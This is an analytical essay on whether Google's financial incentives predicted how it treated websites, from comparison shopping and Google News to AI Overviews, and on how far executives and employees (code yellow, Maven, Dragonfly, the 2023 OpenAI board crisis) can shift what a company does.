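Google opened its own comparison service, Froogle, in Europe in 2004. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017) quotes the line "Froogle simply doesn't work" from a 2006 internal Google document. From 2008, Google put its own comparison results at or near the top of the page, while its ranking rules pushed rivals down. Even the best-placed rival appeared, on average, on page four. Visits to Google's service grew 45-fold in the UK and 35-fold in Germany. Some rivals suddenly lost 85% of their traffic in the UK and up to 92% in Germany. The Commission fined Google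 €2.42 billion.

Shops could list their products on Google's service for free until 2012 in the United States, and for longer in Europe, so the income from it came later. A forecaster who looked only at what the service earned in 2008 would have seen little reason for Google to promote it.

In December 2009, Adam Raff, a founder of the comparison site Foundem, published *Search, but You May Not Find* (Raff, 2009), which called search engines the internet's gatekeepers and argued for neutrality rules. *Search Engine Neutrality?* (Lewis, 2009) reports that Raff objected to Google demoting his site and favoring its own maps. His article is a weak test of forecasting because he was mostly describing what had already happened, and his company stood to gain from the rules he wanted.

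Flight search is a better test of whether incentives predicted Google's behavior. When Google agreed in 2010 to buy ITA, whose software finds air fares, Expedia, Kayak and other travel companies formed a coalition to oppose the deal. They warned that Google would steer travelers to a service of its own. American regulators allowed the purchase in April 2011, with conditions mostly about rivals' access to the software. Google launched its own flight search that September.

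The European Commission ruled on that service, among others, on 23 July 2026. It applied the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that sets duties for "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses rely on to reach customers. The law forbids gatekeepers from self-preferencing, or favoring their own services over those of others that depend on the platform. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) puts the fine for search at €460 million, with the rest of the total for Google's app store.

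*Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Commission's test. Google is in breach if it offers a service distinct from web search, others offer something similar, and Google treats its own better. A box on the results page counts as a distinct service if it lets people filter and compare offers, or if Google fills it from a pre-selected set of suppliers. The Commission found nine such services: product comparison, flights, trains, lodging, local places, Google Maps, translation, sports results and games. It dated the breach to March 2024, when the duty took effect. The finding does not cover AI Overviews.

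Google earns no direct income when someone plays solitaire on the results page, so direct income can't explain all nine. Either a wish to keep people on Google's pages or a wish to save them a click could. The US Federal Trade Commission took the second view of similar complaints when it closed its inquiry into search bias in 2013, concluding that Google's changes could plausibly have improved its product.

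Google's response to the ruling gives another small test. On 8 September, Foo reported in *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results* that Google would place one specialized search engine at the top of the page and two more below it, then list hotels or restaurants without real-time prices. Januschewsky (2026) argues in *Google Self-Preferencing* that Google kept favoring its own services wherever doing so earned money. His evidence is a single search from a campaign group's comparison, in which Google's carousel of travel ads still topped the results for things to do in Brussels five days after the deadline. The Commission's findings in July partly support his argument. It reported "substantial progress" on Google's free shopping, hotel and flight listings while it was still assessing the changes to shopping ads, but it was also still assessing sports results, which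 aren't ads.

### Whose websites lost

Google clearly harmed some comparison sites, but courts have found it harder to settle how much. Hajdari (2026), in *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine*, reports that a Swedish court awarded PriceRunner about €1.7 billion in July 2026. A Berlin court awarded the German site Idealo €465 million, about 14% of what it had sought.

Harming comparison sites doesn't necessarily harm the open web, though. Manne, who heads a think tank often critical of antitrust cases against technology companies, quotes the search journalist Danny Sullivan's view that a search engine is supposed to send people to sites that have the information, "not to send you to other search engines". A hotel's own site may gain when Google demotes Booking.com. Google told Foo that earlier changes under the DMA had cut free direct-booking traffic to European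 businesses by 30%.

*Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that every figure behind Google's warnings about the new European layout comes from Google. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reports Google's finding that traffic to intermediaries stayed largely flat, so it is unclear who gained the visits that hotels lost. Google's incentives predicted its conduct well in these cases, but that conduct took visits from one group of sites and may have sent some of those visits to another group.

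### Featured snippets

In a 2004 interview with Playboy, Larry Page said Google wanted to get people off its site and to the right place as fast as possible. Ten years later, Google began copying extracts from web pages into a box above the results, called a featured snippet. Questions such as why a pool is green attract few ads, so Google gave up little income by answering them on its own page.

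The effect on traffic depended on the site. In 2017 Ahrefs found that the box drew 8.6% of clicks and the first ordinary result below it 19.6%, compared with 26% for the first result on pages without a box. A page that Google moved from fifth place into the box could gain visitors, while the page in first place usually lost some. Sites whose visitors needed only a one-line answer did worst. The news site The Outline reported that CelebrityNetWorth, which estimates the wealth of famous people, lost about 65% of its traffic in the year after Google began showing its figures in boxes.

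A featured snippet quoted one page and linked to it. Site owners could opt out with the "no snippet" setting (Tobitt, 2025, *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping*). Most complaints came after snippets appeared, so they are better evidence of the effect on traffic than of how well anyone predicted Google's behavior.

### AMP and third-party cookies

In October 2015, Google announced Accelerated Mobile Pages (AMP), a stripped-down page format that loaded quickly on phones, usually from Google's own servers. Google had two financial reasons to want this format. Slow pages were pushing readers towards apps such as Facebook, where Google sold no ads, and a format that Google largely controlled would keep readers close to its own services.

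For several years, a news article generally had to use Google's AMP format to appear in the carousel of top stories on phones. In 2018, a group of web developers warned in an open letter that AMP was reinforcing Google's dominance of the web. They were right about the pressure on publishers, which lasted until Google dropped the requirement in 2021. Publishers could then stop using AMP and remain eligible for the carousel.

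Third-party cookies are small files that let an advertising company recognize the same browser on many sites. In January 2020, Google said it would remove them from Chrome within two years. This would have done little harm to Google's search ads, which rely mainly on what people type, but a lot of harm to other websites. In Google's own 2019 test, the 500 largest publishers in its ad system earned on average 52% less from visitors without these cookies. Publishers and rival advertising companies predicted that the plan would move advertisers' money to Google, and they complained to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA accepted binding commitments from Google in 2022.

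Google postponed removing third-party cookies from Chrome three times and abandoned the plan in July 2024. In April 2025, it also dropped a proposed prompt asking users whether to allow those cookies.

The predicted harm therefore never happened. The regulator may plausibly have prevented it, but then the forecast was about a Google without supervision and remains untested. Google's desire to protect its income from ads on other sites could also explain the outcome, but Google already had that income when it announced the plan in 2020. Concern for privacy would also have predicted the original announcement, since Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox were already blocking such cookies.

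### Free tools and a safer browser

Google's engineers help write the open standards that browsers follow. The company publishes most of Chrome's code, which Microsoft used to build its Edge browser. The pool shop can use Google's free tools, Analytics to count its visitors and Search Console to see which searches lead to its pages. Google's list of dangerous sites also protects people who use rival browsers. In 2018, Chrome began marking every unencrypted page as "not secure", which pushed many sites to adopt encryption.

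These projects better fit the view of websites as complements to search, because a faster and safer web gives people more reasons to search. A forecaster who expected Google to weaken websites wherever it could would have predicted none of them. The programmer Joel Spolsky had described the general strategy in a 2002 essay, arguing that smart companies try to make the products that complement theirs cheap and plentiful. He deserves only partial credit for predicting the projects, because he wasn't writing about Google and didn't name them.

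The same view predicts where this generosity should stop. In 2011, Google began encrypting searches by signed-in users. This protected the users, but it also meant Google stopped telling websites which words had brought those visitors. Google kept giving that information to advertisers, its customers, when somebody clicked their ads.

### When Google News left Spain

Google News collects headlines and opening lines from many news sites and links to the articles. Publishers have long accused it of taking their readers. A Spanish law required such services to pay for extracts from January 2015 and did not let publishers waive the fee. Google showed no ads on Google News, so it would have had to run the service at a loss. It closed the Spanish edition on 16 December 2014.

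Calzada and Gil's *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (2020) found that daily visits to Spanish news outlets fell by between 8% and 14% after Google News closed in Spain. INFORMS's *News Aggregator Websites Play Critical Role in Driving Readers* (2020) explains that the comparison was with outlets in France and Italy, where Google News stayed open. Smaller outlets lost the most.

Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, studied the same closure using the browsing records of people who used Microsoft products. They matched each Google News user with a non-user who read the same kinds of news after the closure. If the two had the same tastes, any difference in their reading before the closure must have come from Google News. The closure cut Google News users' views of publishers' pages by 10%. These users also read less breaking news and fewer stories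 that their favorite papers covered poorly.

The loss fell mostly on small publishers. Large ones saw no significant change overall, though people opened their home pages more often and their articles less. This difference may help explain why publishers disagreed about Google News, since readers go directly to well-known newspapers' sites but small publishers depend on others to send them readers.

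Germany offers a weaker test. Publishers there could choose whether Google showed extracts from their articles. Calzada and Gil found no significant effect on visits to the outlets that refused, taken together, but an 8% fall at those owned by Axel Springer. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that German publishers gave in after traffic fell by as much as 40%. Both figures can be right, because Springer's 40% covered only visits from Google's search results, while the study counted visits from all sources. The law was meant to strengthen publishers against Google, but Google then got a free license. It instead weakened Google's smaller German competitors, which did not get free licenses, and several of them cut back or closed.

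An aggregator can take visits from publishers and still increase their combined total. Suppose someone reads 20 articles a week without an aggregator. With one, she opens 17 in her usual ways and five through its links, for a total of 22. Publishers would be right that the aggregator took three visits from them, even though their combined total rose by two.

### Shorter previews and missing news

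In 2019, Google tested shortened news previews, and a moderate version cut publishers' traffic by 45%. According to Google's *Now is the time to fix the EU copyright directive*, this version still showed the publication's title, the web address and video thumbnails. Many users went to social media, video sites and other non-news sites instead.

The number of searches rose during that test because people had to look again for what they wanted. Google also interpreted extra searches this way in September 2026, when it told Foo that Europeans who had to retype their queries were dissatisfied with the new layout. But when people search more with AI Overviews, Google presents the increase as a sign that they find Search more helpful. An increase in searches therefore doesn't show whether people find Search more helpful or are struggling to find what they want.

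A later experiment helps show whether Google needs publishers. Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025) describes how the company removed European press articles from Search, Google News and Discover, its feed of suggested articles, for 1% of users in eight countries. Over two and a half months, daily users fell by 0.8% and search ad income didn't change. MediaPost's *Google Test Shows Content Has No Measurable Impact On Ad Revenue* adds that income from Discover fell by 2%, but Discover contributes little to the total.

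Google published this result while negotiating what to pay publishers, so it had a reason to want a low estimate of what news was worth to it. Liu (2025) reports in *Our experiment on the value of European news content* that an outside firm, Coalfire, later confirmed that Google had run the test and done the calculations correctly. The test was short and removed only news, leaving in place pages such as the reviews and how-to guides that people read before they buy something. It is still the closest thing to a measurement of what Google would lose if part of the web disappeared. Removing news cost Google almost no advertising revenue, which weakens the theory that self-interest will make Google look after its suppliers.

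### Why AI answers may work differently

Google's 2019 test and the Spanish closure both concern short previews, which help people find an article but rarely tell them all they wanted to know.

An AI Overview usually goes further than an aggregator. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* argues against applying the aggregator studies to AI because an aggregator mainly sends people on to other pages, while an Overview can give them what they need before they reach a link. In the earlier count, a reader with an AI summary might open 12 articles in her usual ways and one through the summary's links, for a total of 13 instead of 20. Those numbers are invented, but the experiment by Agarwal and Sen points in the same direction.

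The subject probably matters too, because people who see a headline about a council scandal often want to read the story, whereas people with a green pool want to know how to treat it. An AI feature that offered only a sentence about each source might still increase visits to those sources, as Google News did.

### The tally

| Prediction | Cases | Made before the event? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
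| Google will favor its own service over sites that compete for the same advertisers | Shopping, flights | Shopping: mostly no. Flights: yes | Correct about Google's conduct in both |
| Showing other sites' text will cut their visits | Featured snippets, Google News | Mostly no | Mixed for snippets, wrong for Google News |
| Google will use its control of web technology against other sites | AMP, third-party cookies | AMP: partly. Cookies: yes | Right for some years on AMP, no harm from the cookie plan |
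| Google will improve the web where that makes search more useful | Standards, free tools, browser security | Only in general terms | Mostly correct |

Incentives best predicted how Google treated a website when the two competed for the same advertisers' money. They were worse at predicting how a new feature would change traffic, partly because traffic depends on what readers do, and Google's accounts contain little information about that. Forecasters also tended to treat Google's plans as permanent, and were wrong about both AMP and cookies.

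These cases are few, and people remember the warnings that came true. The flights forecast is the only clearly correct prediction about a particular Google product, and the travel companies that made it had an interest in giving that warning whether or not they believed it.

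## How much can individual managers and employees change what a company does?

A forecast based on a company's income leaves out the people who work there. This omission is harmless if anyone in the same job would make the same decisions, but it matters a great deal if a head of search, or a few thousand engineers, can get the company to do things we wouldn't predict from its income.

### Selection and discretion

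One view is that companies end up with employees who work to increase revenue, because they hire applicants who like the business, promote managers who meet their targets and pay senior staff partly in shares. A Google manager who loves hobby sites will still spend the year on shopping searches if her target is to increase them.

Promotion can fill senior jobs with managers who put revenue first, even if nobody asks what they believe. Suppose a company starts with equal numbers of managers who put revenue first and managers who put websites first. In each round of promotions, 30% of the first group and 20% of the second move up. Among the managers promoted in all four of the first four rounds, those who put revenue first outnumber the others by about five to one.

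The other view is that companies can seldom decide on income alone, because nobody knows beforehand which option will earn the most. In the invented example of an AI Overview, a 3% change in ad income made the difference between profit and loss, and few managers can forecast ad income that closely. They have to guess, and people with different backgrounds and values will guess differently. Google's slides on publisher controls, exhibit PXR0026, listed six options, and the staff who wrote them could have recommended a different one.

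If selection is strong, replacing a manager should change little, and staff protests should succeed only when giving in would cost the company little money. But if managers have real discretion, a new manager should sometimes make lasting changes to the company's direction, even when they reduce its income.

### What chief executives explain

In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) looked for managers' discretion by following them from one company to the next. They tracked slightly more than 500 top managers, each of whom had spent at least three years at each of two or more American firms. They first estimated how much of each firm's policies they could explain by its usual behavior, the year and its circumstances, and then how much more they could explain by adding the managers' identities.

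Accounting for individual managers raised the share of variation explained by just over four percentage points on average. The gain was about 11 points for the number of acquisitions but only two for debt. Managers also seemed to bring their habits to new firms. If a manager's first firm carried one percentage point more debt than expected, the second tended to carry about half a point more. The differences in performance were also large. A manager at the 75th percentile raised a firm's return on assets by about three percentage points, and one at the 25th percentile lowered it by about as much.

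Firms don't pick managers at random. A board that wants to buy other companies may hire someone known for acquisitions, in which case the board made the decision. Bertrand and Schoar found that policies changed after the manager arrived rather than before, which counts against the idea that managers merely join changes already under way. But a board might well wait for its new manager before starting, and Bertrand and Schoar say they can't estimate a causal effect.

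Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, avoided this problem by studying departures that the firm hadn't chosen. *Managers Who Lack Style* (Small, 2011), a summary of an earlier version, describes a panel of 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007, in which chief executives left because of death, illness or, in some tests, natural retirement. After these departures, the firms' growth, investment, debt and profits did not change unusually. In the published version, firms' policies became unusually variable only after departures that weren't accidental, and more so when the firm probably had many candidates to choose from.

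Fee and colleagues conclude that managers have styles and that boards anticipate them. This is close to the selection view, because it implies that a new chief executive changes the company largely in the way the board wanted. They also find that managers' styles don't transfer from one employer to another, which directly contradicts Bertrand and Schoar.

Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to repeat the original result and generally found smaller effects. They then randomly assigned managers in the data to firms where those managers had never worked. The fake careers produced results about as strong as the real ones, so much of the apparent managerial style may come from the statistical method.

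A related dispute is over how much chief executives affect profits. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) cite an analysis of American firms that attributes 13% of the variation in return on assets to the chief executive, 19% to the company, 12% to the industry and 4% to the year, and leaves 52% unexplained. Some of that 13% could be luck. If 20 chief executives each served five years and chance decided every year's profit, their five-year averages would still differ, and a simple analysis would credit them with about 19% of the variation.

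Markus Fitza estimated in 2014 that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variation in company performance could be attributed to chief executives and clearly distinguished from chance. Quigley and Graffin (2017) replied that he had misread his models and used a method that handles this kind of data badly. In *How much do CEOs really matter*, Fitza (2017) answered that even the better methods don't support the larger estimate under realistic assumptions about luck. The size of the effect depends heavily on those assumptions because several years of good luck look very much like the work of a good chief executive.

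The best recent evidence again comes from deaths. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026) examines 449 deaths of serving chief executives at American public companies, 152 of them sudden. After a sudden death, the share price fell by only 1.7% on average on the day of the news. But over four days, it fell by at least 13% in the worst tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in the best tenth. Investors also seem to have been right about which deaths mattered. Over the next three years, firms with price reactions in the bottom third failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar firms, while those in the top third failed 5.7 points less often.

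Jenter and colleagues agree with Fee and colleagues that the average effect on operating performance is close to zero, and explain that gains and losses cancel out. Cancellation can't be the whole explanation, because Fee and colleagues also looked for unusual variability and found none after unplanned departures. However, their sample was smaller and combined sudden deaths with deaths after an illness, which gives a company time to prepare. Jenter and colleagues found unusually varied performance only after sudden deaths.

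So some chief executives matter a great deal to their companies. But this research measures profits, share prices and policies such as debt. By those measures, a chief executive who raised the share price by keeping readers on the search results page would count as successful.

It also offers little evidence about managers further down. *Managers and Productivity in Retail* studies two large chains in which company policy mostly fixes how managers run a store, and finds that individual managers still explain much of the difference in productivity between stores. This shows how a middle manager can affect results without changing policy. Dessein and Santos, in *Managerial Style and Attention*, give a theoretical reason why the effect might be larger in a complicated business. Managers have limited attention and spend it on what they know, which magnifies small differences in expertise. A head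 of search who came from advertising might therefore make different decisions from one who had spent a career on ranking, even with the same values and targets.

### Founders who hold the votes

Founders are the most likely exception to the selection view, because no board selected them and boards often cannot remove them. Jenter and colleagues found that share prices fell by about 6% on average after the sudden death of a young founder who was still chief executive, and rose by about 7% after the death of an old one. They suggest that founders have more control or are harder to remove, which magnifies the effect of both good and bad founders.

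Share structures can make a founder's control permanent. Alphabet has one class of shares with one vote each, another with ten and a third with none. If a founder owns 12 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the other 88 shares carry one vote each, the founder has 120 of the 208 votes, or 58%. Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up their executive jobs at Alphabet in December 2019, but their ten-vote shares still give them just over half of the company's votes together. Mark Zuckerberg alone holds a majority of the votes at Meta.

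A founder in the example bears only 12 cents of each dollar the company loses. A founder who cared about hobby sites could therefore protect them mostly at other shareholders' expense. Page and Brin told investors in 2004 that they chose this structure so that Google could resist pressure for short-term results.

Alphabet's founders may have used their voting control to put other concerns ahead of income at least once. In 2010, after hackers attacked Google from China, the company stopped censoring its Chinese search results and in effect gave up its search engine there. Press reports credited Sergey Brin, who was born in the Soviet Union, with pushing for the decision. But the two founders held the same power when Google launched AI Overviews without a new control for publishers. Their voting control allows them to accept lower income for the sake of the web, but it is no reason to expect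 that they will, and it protects them from employees and other shareholders who might want them to.

### Leaving, complaining and being hard to replace

Employees have no such votes. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organization gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people stay longer and so gives voice more time to work.

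The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, since managers listen more carefully to somebody who might leave. But actual exit can weaken voice. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which kept giving poor service even though trucks were taking their freight. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks, so the railways lost their most persistent critics. Similarly, if the engineers who care most about websites leave Google, they can no longer argue for websites when Google makes decisions about the results page.

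The writer Cory Doctorow has applied a version of this argument to technology companies. He coined the word "enshittification" for the way platforms become worse for their users and then for the businesses that depend on them. In his account, companies always had reasons to make their platforms worse, but competition, regulation, users' ability to modify products and the companies' own workers held them back. Many engineers believed in their company's mission, and they could refuse to make a product worse because engineers were scarce and could easily find another job. He argues that workers lost that power once companies began mass layoffs.

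Layoffs at technology companies rose sharply. The tracking site Layoffs.fyi counted about 165,000 job cuts in 2022, 264,000 in 2023 and more than 150,000 in 2024. Google announced 12,000 of them in January 2023. Its treatment of protesters also changed. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against a military contract, and there were no mass dismissals. In April 2024, it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2024 protesters occupied offices, while most of the 2018 protesters signed a letter.

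Other aspects of the timing fit Doctorow's argument less well. Alphabet had about 157,000 employees at the end of 2021, 190,000 a year later and 183,000 at the end of 2024, so it shrank from its peak but remained larger than before the boom. The shortage of skilled workers also shifted to AI researchers instead of disappearing. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A few hundred AI researchers probably have more power to refuse than any group of engineers had ten years ago, but they work on models and seldom decide how many links appear under an answer.

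The harder problem for Doctorow is that Google demoted comparison sites from 2008 and pressed publishers to adopt AMP in 2015, while engineers were scarce. Engineers may have quietly refused to build worse products, which would have left little trace. Still, their scarcity alone evidently wasn't enough to protect websites.

### The code yellow

In an email of 5 February 2019, the Google advertising manager Jerry Dischler declared a "code yellow" for search revenue, an internal emergency that takes people away from their usual work (*Fwd: CONFIDENTIAL: search revenue code yellow*, Fisher and Dischler, 2019). His reasons were that searches were growing more slowly than forecast, especially on desktop computers, that changes meant to raise revenue were behind schedule, and that some groups of advertisers were spending less. He asked the heads of Search and Chrome to each name somebody to find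 out why searches had slowed. The emergency would end once revenue had met the forecast for at least a week and the planned launches were on track.

Dischler also asked recipients to keep the message within a small group, partly because "we also pride ourselves in not asking our teams to worry about revenue". Many engineers do work separately from revenue concerns. Ryan Moulton, who worked on search, wrote in 2021 that his team had deliberately launched ranking changes that cut revenue substantially (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Search Team Launched Changes That Negatively Impacted Revenue Substantially*, 2021). He said in 2025 that people in search don't see revenue numbers. Moulton was defending his own team, but his account is compatible with the code yellow if Google shielded engineers, but not their managers, from revenue targets.

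The thread *Re: Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2019) contains the managers' side of the argument. Google's finance staff wanted a few million more daily desktop users in the United States and Germany. Shashi Thakur, a vice president for search, refused to commit to that number because he had no way to produce it. "There was a good reason our founders separated search from ads", he wrote, and asked whether they could take the matter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

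His colleague Nick Fox explained the disagreement by comparing Google to a factory, whose revenue is the price of each product times the number sold. The advertising team worked systematically on the price, or what Google earned per search, and thought the search team did too little to increase the number of searches. Fox still thought the search team's approach was right. He wrote that the advertising approach produced strong revenue growth but also results like two and a half screens of ads on a phone.

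Thakur compared search to a shopping mall to explain why the number of searches was a bad target. In his analogy, each product a visitor looks at is a search. A well-run mall helps people find what they need quickly, so they look at fewer products on each visit but come back more often. Similarly, a better search engine might get fewer searches at first. A company-wide target of 2% more commercial searches in 2019 would therefore have discouraged some improvements. Thakur proposed a later deadline, and then another manager removed the 2% figure altogether because she feared that a leak would raise investors' expectations.

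On 6 February Ben Gomes, the head of search, wrote that "we are getting too close to the money". He thought it was fine for his team to help investigate the loss of searches "but not to help with revenue loss". The protest was mild, since he added that he could be persuaded either way. Fox's reply to earlier complaints shows the pressure on the search team more clearly. He suggested that such requests might be the new reality of their jobs, because they were responsible for search, search earned the company's money and revenue was weak.

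The emergency lasted seven weeks, and Google reassigned engineers from the search and Chrome teams to find out why searches had slowed, according to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023). By the end, revenue was back on target but searches were still weak. In March, Gomes drafted another objection, pointing out that Google could easily get more searches in ways that would annoy users, such as by turning off spelling correction. He wrote that he was "deeply deeply uncomfortable" with this.

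*Re: Important SQV Update* (Dischler, 2019) shows the argument continuing in April and May, when the advertising team wanted Chrome to undo a change to its address bar that had reduced searches. The advertising team had approved the change, which was by then seven months old. Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, said everyone agreed that undoing it would be worse for users. He offered other ways to increase searches, including moving search suggestions higher in the address bar. Fox thought the lost revenue was large, but warned that forcing Chrome's staff to undo the change could cause resentment and slow their other work.

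Dischler wrote again on 3 May. He said Google was about to miss investors' expectations again, which would make sales staff miss their quota and hurt both the share price and morale. He asked how badly they wanted "to hit our numbers this quarter" and whether they should reconsider. He also mentioned that the search team was helping to speed up a new phone layout that would be "very revenue positive". Three months earlier, Gomes had objected to helping with revenue.

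The exchange ends without a decision. In it, a product manager uses staff morale to bargain over how to get more searches, not whether to. The compromise may not have helped websites, because Chrome's address bar also suggests pages to open directly, and moving search suggestions up could send more people to Google's results page first.

Zitron's *The Man Who Killed Google Search* (2024) turned these emails into a popular story. He casts Gomes as a hero and Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, as the villain who pushed him out. Zitron also suggests that a major ranking update in March 2019 restored traffic to low-quality sites in order to produce more searches, though he says he is guessing.

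Search Engine Roundtable reports that Google called the claim about the ranking update "baseless speculation" and repeated that its ad systems don't affect unpaid results. Google also cited Gomes's testimony at the antitrust trial that turning off spelling correction was an example of something Google would never do. He said the advertising team wanted long-term users too. Google had called him as a defense witness, so he had some reason to be tactful.

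Google is more convincing about ranking, where Zitron's only evidence is timing. But its reply doesn't answer his stronger charge, that the advertising side pushed other teams to undo changes. *In Response To Google*, Zitron's answer on Where's Your Ed At, cites Dischler's later emails as proof of this. Those emails concern page layout and the browser, where Google can gain revenue without changing the order of the results.

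Gomes's record is also too mixed for a story of a hero and a villain. In 2018, the news site The Intercept published a transcript of him encouraging the staff who were building a censored search engine for China. By his own account, he also didn't rely on staff complaints to improve search. In a trial transcript from The Capitol Forum (2023), he says that Google judged its results by systematic tests, and that many employees with opinions about search don't work on it. When a colleague in infrastructure called Google's video search "sad" in 2015, Gomes replied that it needed attention, but he testified that Google had already been improving it.

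Raghavan took over search in 2020 and Gomes moved to education products. The emails don't show whether Gomes's objections were the reason. Platformer's *Google shuffles the search deck* covers the next change, in October 2024, when Raghavan became chief technologist and Fox, from the 2019 thread, succeeded him. Google launched AI Overviews under Raghavan, who had come from advertising, and AI Mode under Fox. Fox had once defended the search team's independence from revenue targets, but he took Google further away from links than Raghavan had. Competition from ChatGPT had grown in the meantime, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives little support to the idea that a different head of search would have protected websites.

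Gomes's testimony weakens Google's current argument that extra searches show how helpful AI Overviews are. He said he never liked the number of searches as a measure, because some changes that help users also lower that number.

### Maven and Dragonfly

Google's employees had their clearest success in 2018, when they protested the company's contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Pichai that opened, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war", and asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy against building military technology. About a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June, Google told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract, and a week later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

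The contract was tiny for Google. It was worth about $15 million at first, according to leaked emails, with hopes that it would grow to as much as $250 million per year. Even the larger sum was less than 0.2% of Alphabet's 2018 revenue of $137 billion. In October 2018, Google also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, citing the new principles as one reason. Google gave up more potential revenue in that case, but it also said it lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won.

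The principles lasted in that form for six years and eight months. In February 2025, Google removed the list of uses it would not pursue, which included weapons. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika explained the change by citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development. Hassabis had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014. By 2025 his job and the market had changed, and he signed the announcement. About 200 DeepMind employees had asked the company in 2024 to end its military contracts, without success.

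The protest changed what Google sold for several years, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

Dragonfly was Google's project to build a censored search engine for China. After The Intercept revealed it in August 2018, about 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more say over ethical questions, and some resigned. A Google executive told a US Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had ended the project.

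Besides the petition, human rights groups campaigned against Dragonfly, and Vice President Mike Pence publicly told Google to stop. The Intercept also reported that Google's privacy staff objected when they learned that the project was using search data from a Chinese website Google owned, and that the Dragonfly team then lost access to the data. If that is right, a few people with authority over data did more practical damage to the project than a thousand signatures. Google gave up future income in China but no existing income.

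### A mass threat and a single resignation at OpenAI

OpenAI's employees exercised far more power in November 2023. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

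This was a strong case of Hirschman's two forces, voice and exit, working together. The staff had a collective demand, a credible place to go and skills that the company couldn't quickly replace. They also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead on those terms if the company collapsed. The letter doesn't show how many people signed out of loyalty to Altman, belief in the mission, fear of standing apart or hope of selling their shares.

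OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose members held no shares in the company, removed the chief executive, and employees who did hold shares restored him, so worker power in this case supported the commercial side. Some of the people most worried about OpenAI's course had already left, including the group that founded Anthropic in 2021. Their departure took critics out of OpenAI and created a competitor that refuses to run ads, so it may have changed the industry more than it changed OpenAI.

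Zoë Hitzig resigned alone from OpenAI on 9 February 2026, the day the company began testing ads in ChatGPT, and explained why in The New York Times. She had spent two years there as a researcher working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

Hitzig didn't object to all advertising, since models are expensive to run. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* describes her concern about what would happen to the record of medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs that people had typed into ChatGPT. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's published principles, but worried that a growing advertising business would give the company strong reasons to override them later. She had worked inside the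 company, and she made this argument about its incentives in advance, so it can be tested.

Her resignation had no visible effect on the ads, which OpenAI went on to expand. The principles she doubted are still OpenAI's stated policy, and a few months is too short a time to show whether she was right. Her objection concerned privacy and the manipulation of users, and had little to do with the websites that ChatGPT's answers draw on.

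### What staff could do for websites

| Case | What changed | For how long | Cost to main income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code yellow | Search managers objected, but revenue work continued | Seven weeks of emergency, with pressure afterwards | None visible |
| Maven | Google left the contract and ruled out weapons work | Under seven years for the policy | Almost none |
| Dragonfly | Google ended the project | No known revival | No existing income |
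| OpenAI letter | Altman returned and most of the board left | Lasting | None, and it probably saved income |
| Hitzig | Nothing visible | – | None |

Employees did not make a company give up a substantial part of the income it already had in any of these cases. Five famous cases are a poor sample, and Moulton's ranking changes may be a counterexample, but the pattern fits the selection view better than the other view.

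AI answers are harder for staff to change than any of these projects were. A change to the results page that cut Google's "Search & other" income by 1% would cost about $2.5 billion a year, ten times the highest estimate for Maven. Maven and Dragonfly were also single projects that staff could describe in a sentence and a company could cancel. The effect of AI Overviews on websites came from hundreds of small decisions about which searches trigger one, how long it is and where the links go, so engineers who dislike the overall result may have no single decision to refuse.

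Employees who care about websites are therefore more likely to succeed when they push for choices that cost the company little. In their experiment, Agarwal and Sen found that Overviews had no detectable effect on ad clicks, so someone inside Google could argue for showing fewer of them, or giving links more room, without asking the company to give up much advertising. The main obstacle would be the fear of losing users to ChatGPT. Sabharwal's approach in 2019 also seems more promising than a plain refusal. He accepted the advertising team's target and offered other ways to meet it, which gave his colleagues a reason to leave his product alone.

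The choice of targets may matter more than any one launch. A team that has to report how many visits its feature sends to websites must explain a fall, which might not come up if the team reported only Google's own measures of searches and satisfaction. A middle manager can sometimes add website visits to a report without asking the chief executive to change strategy, though whoever sets the bonuses decides how much that number counts.

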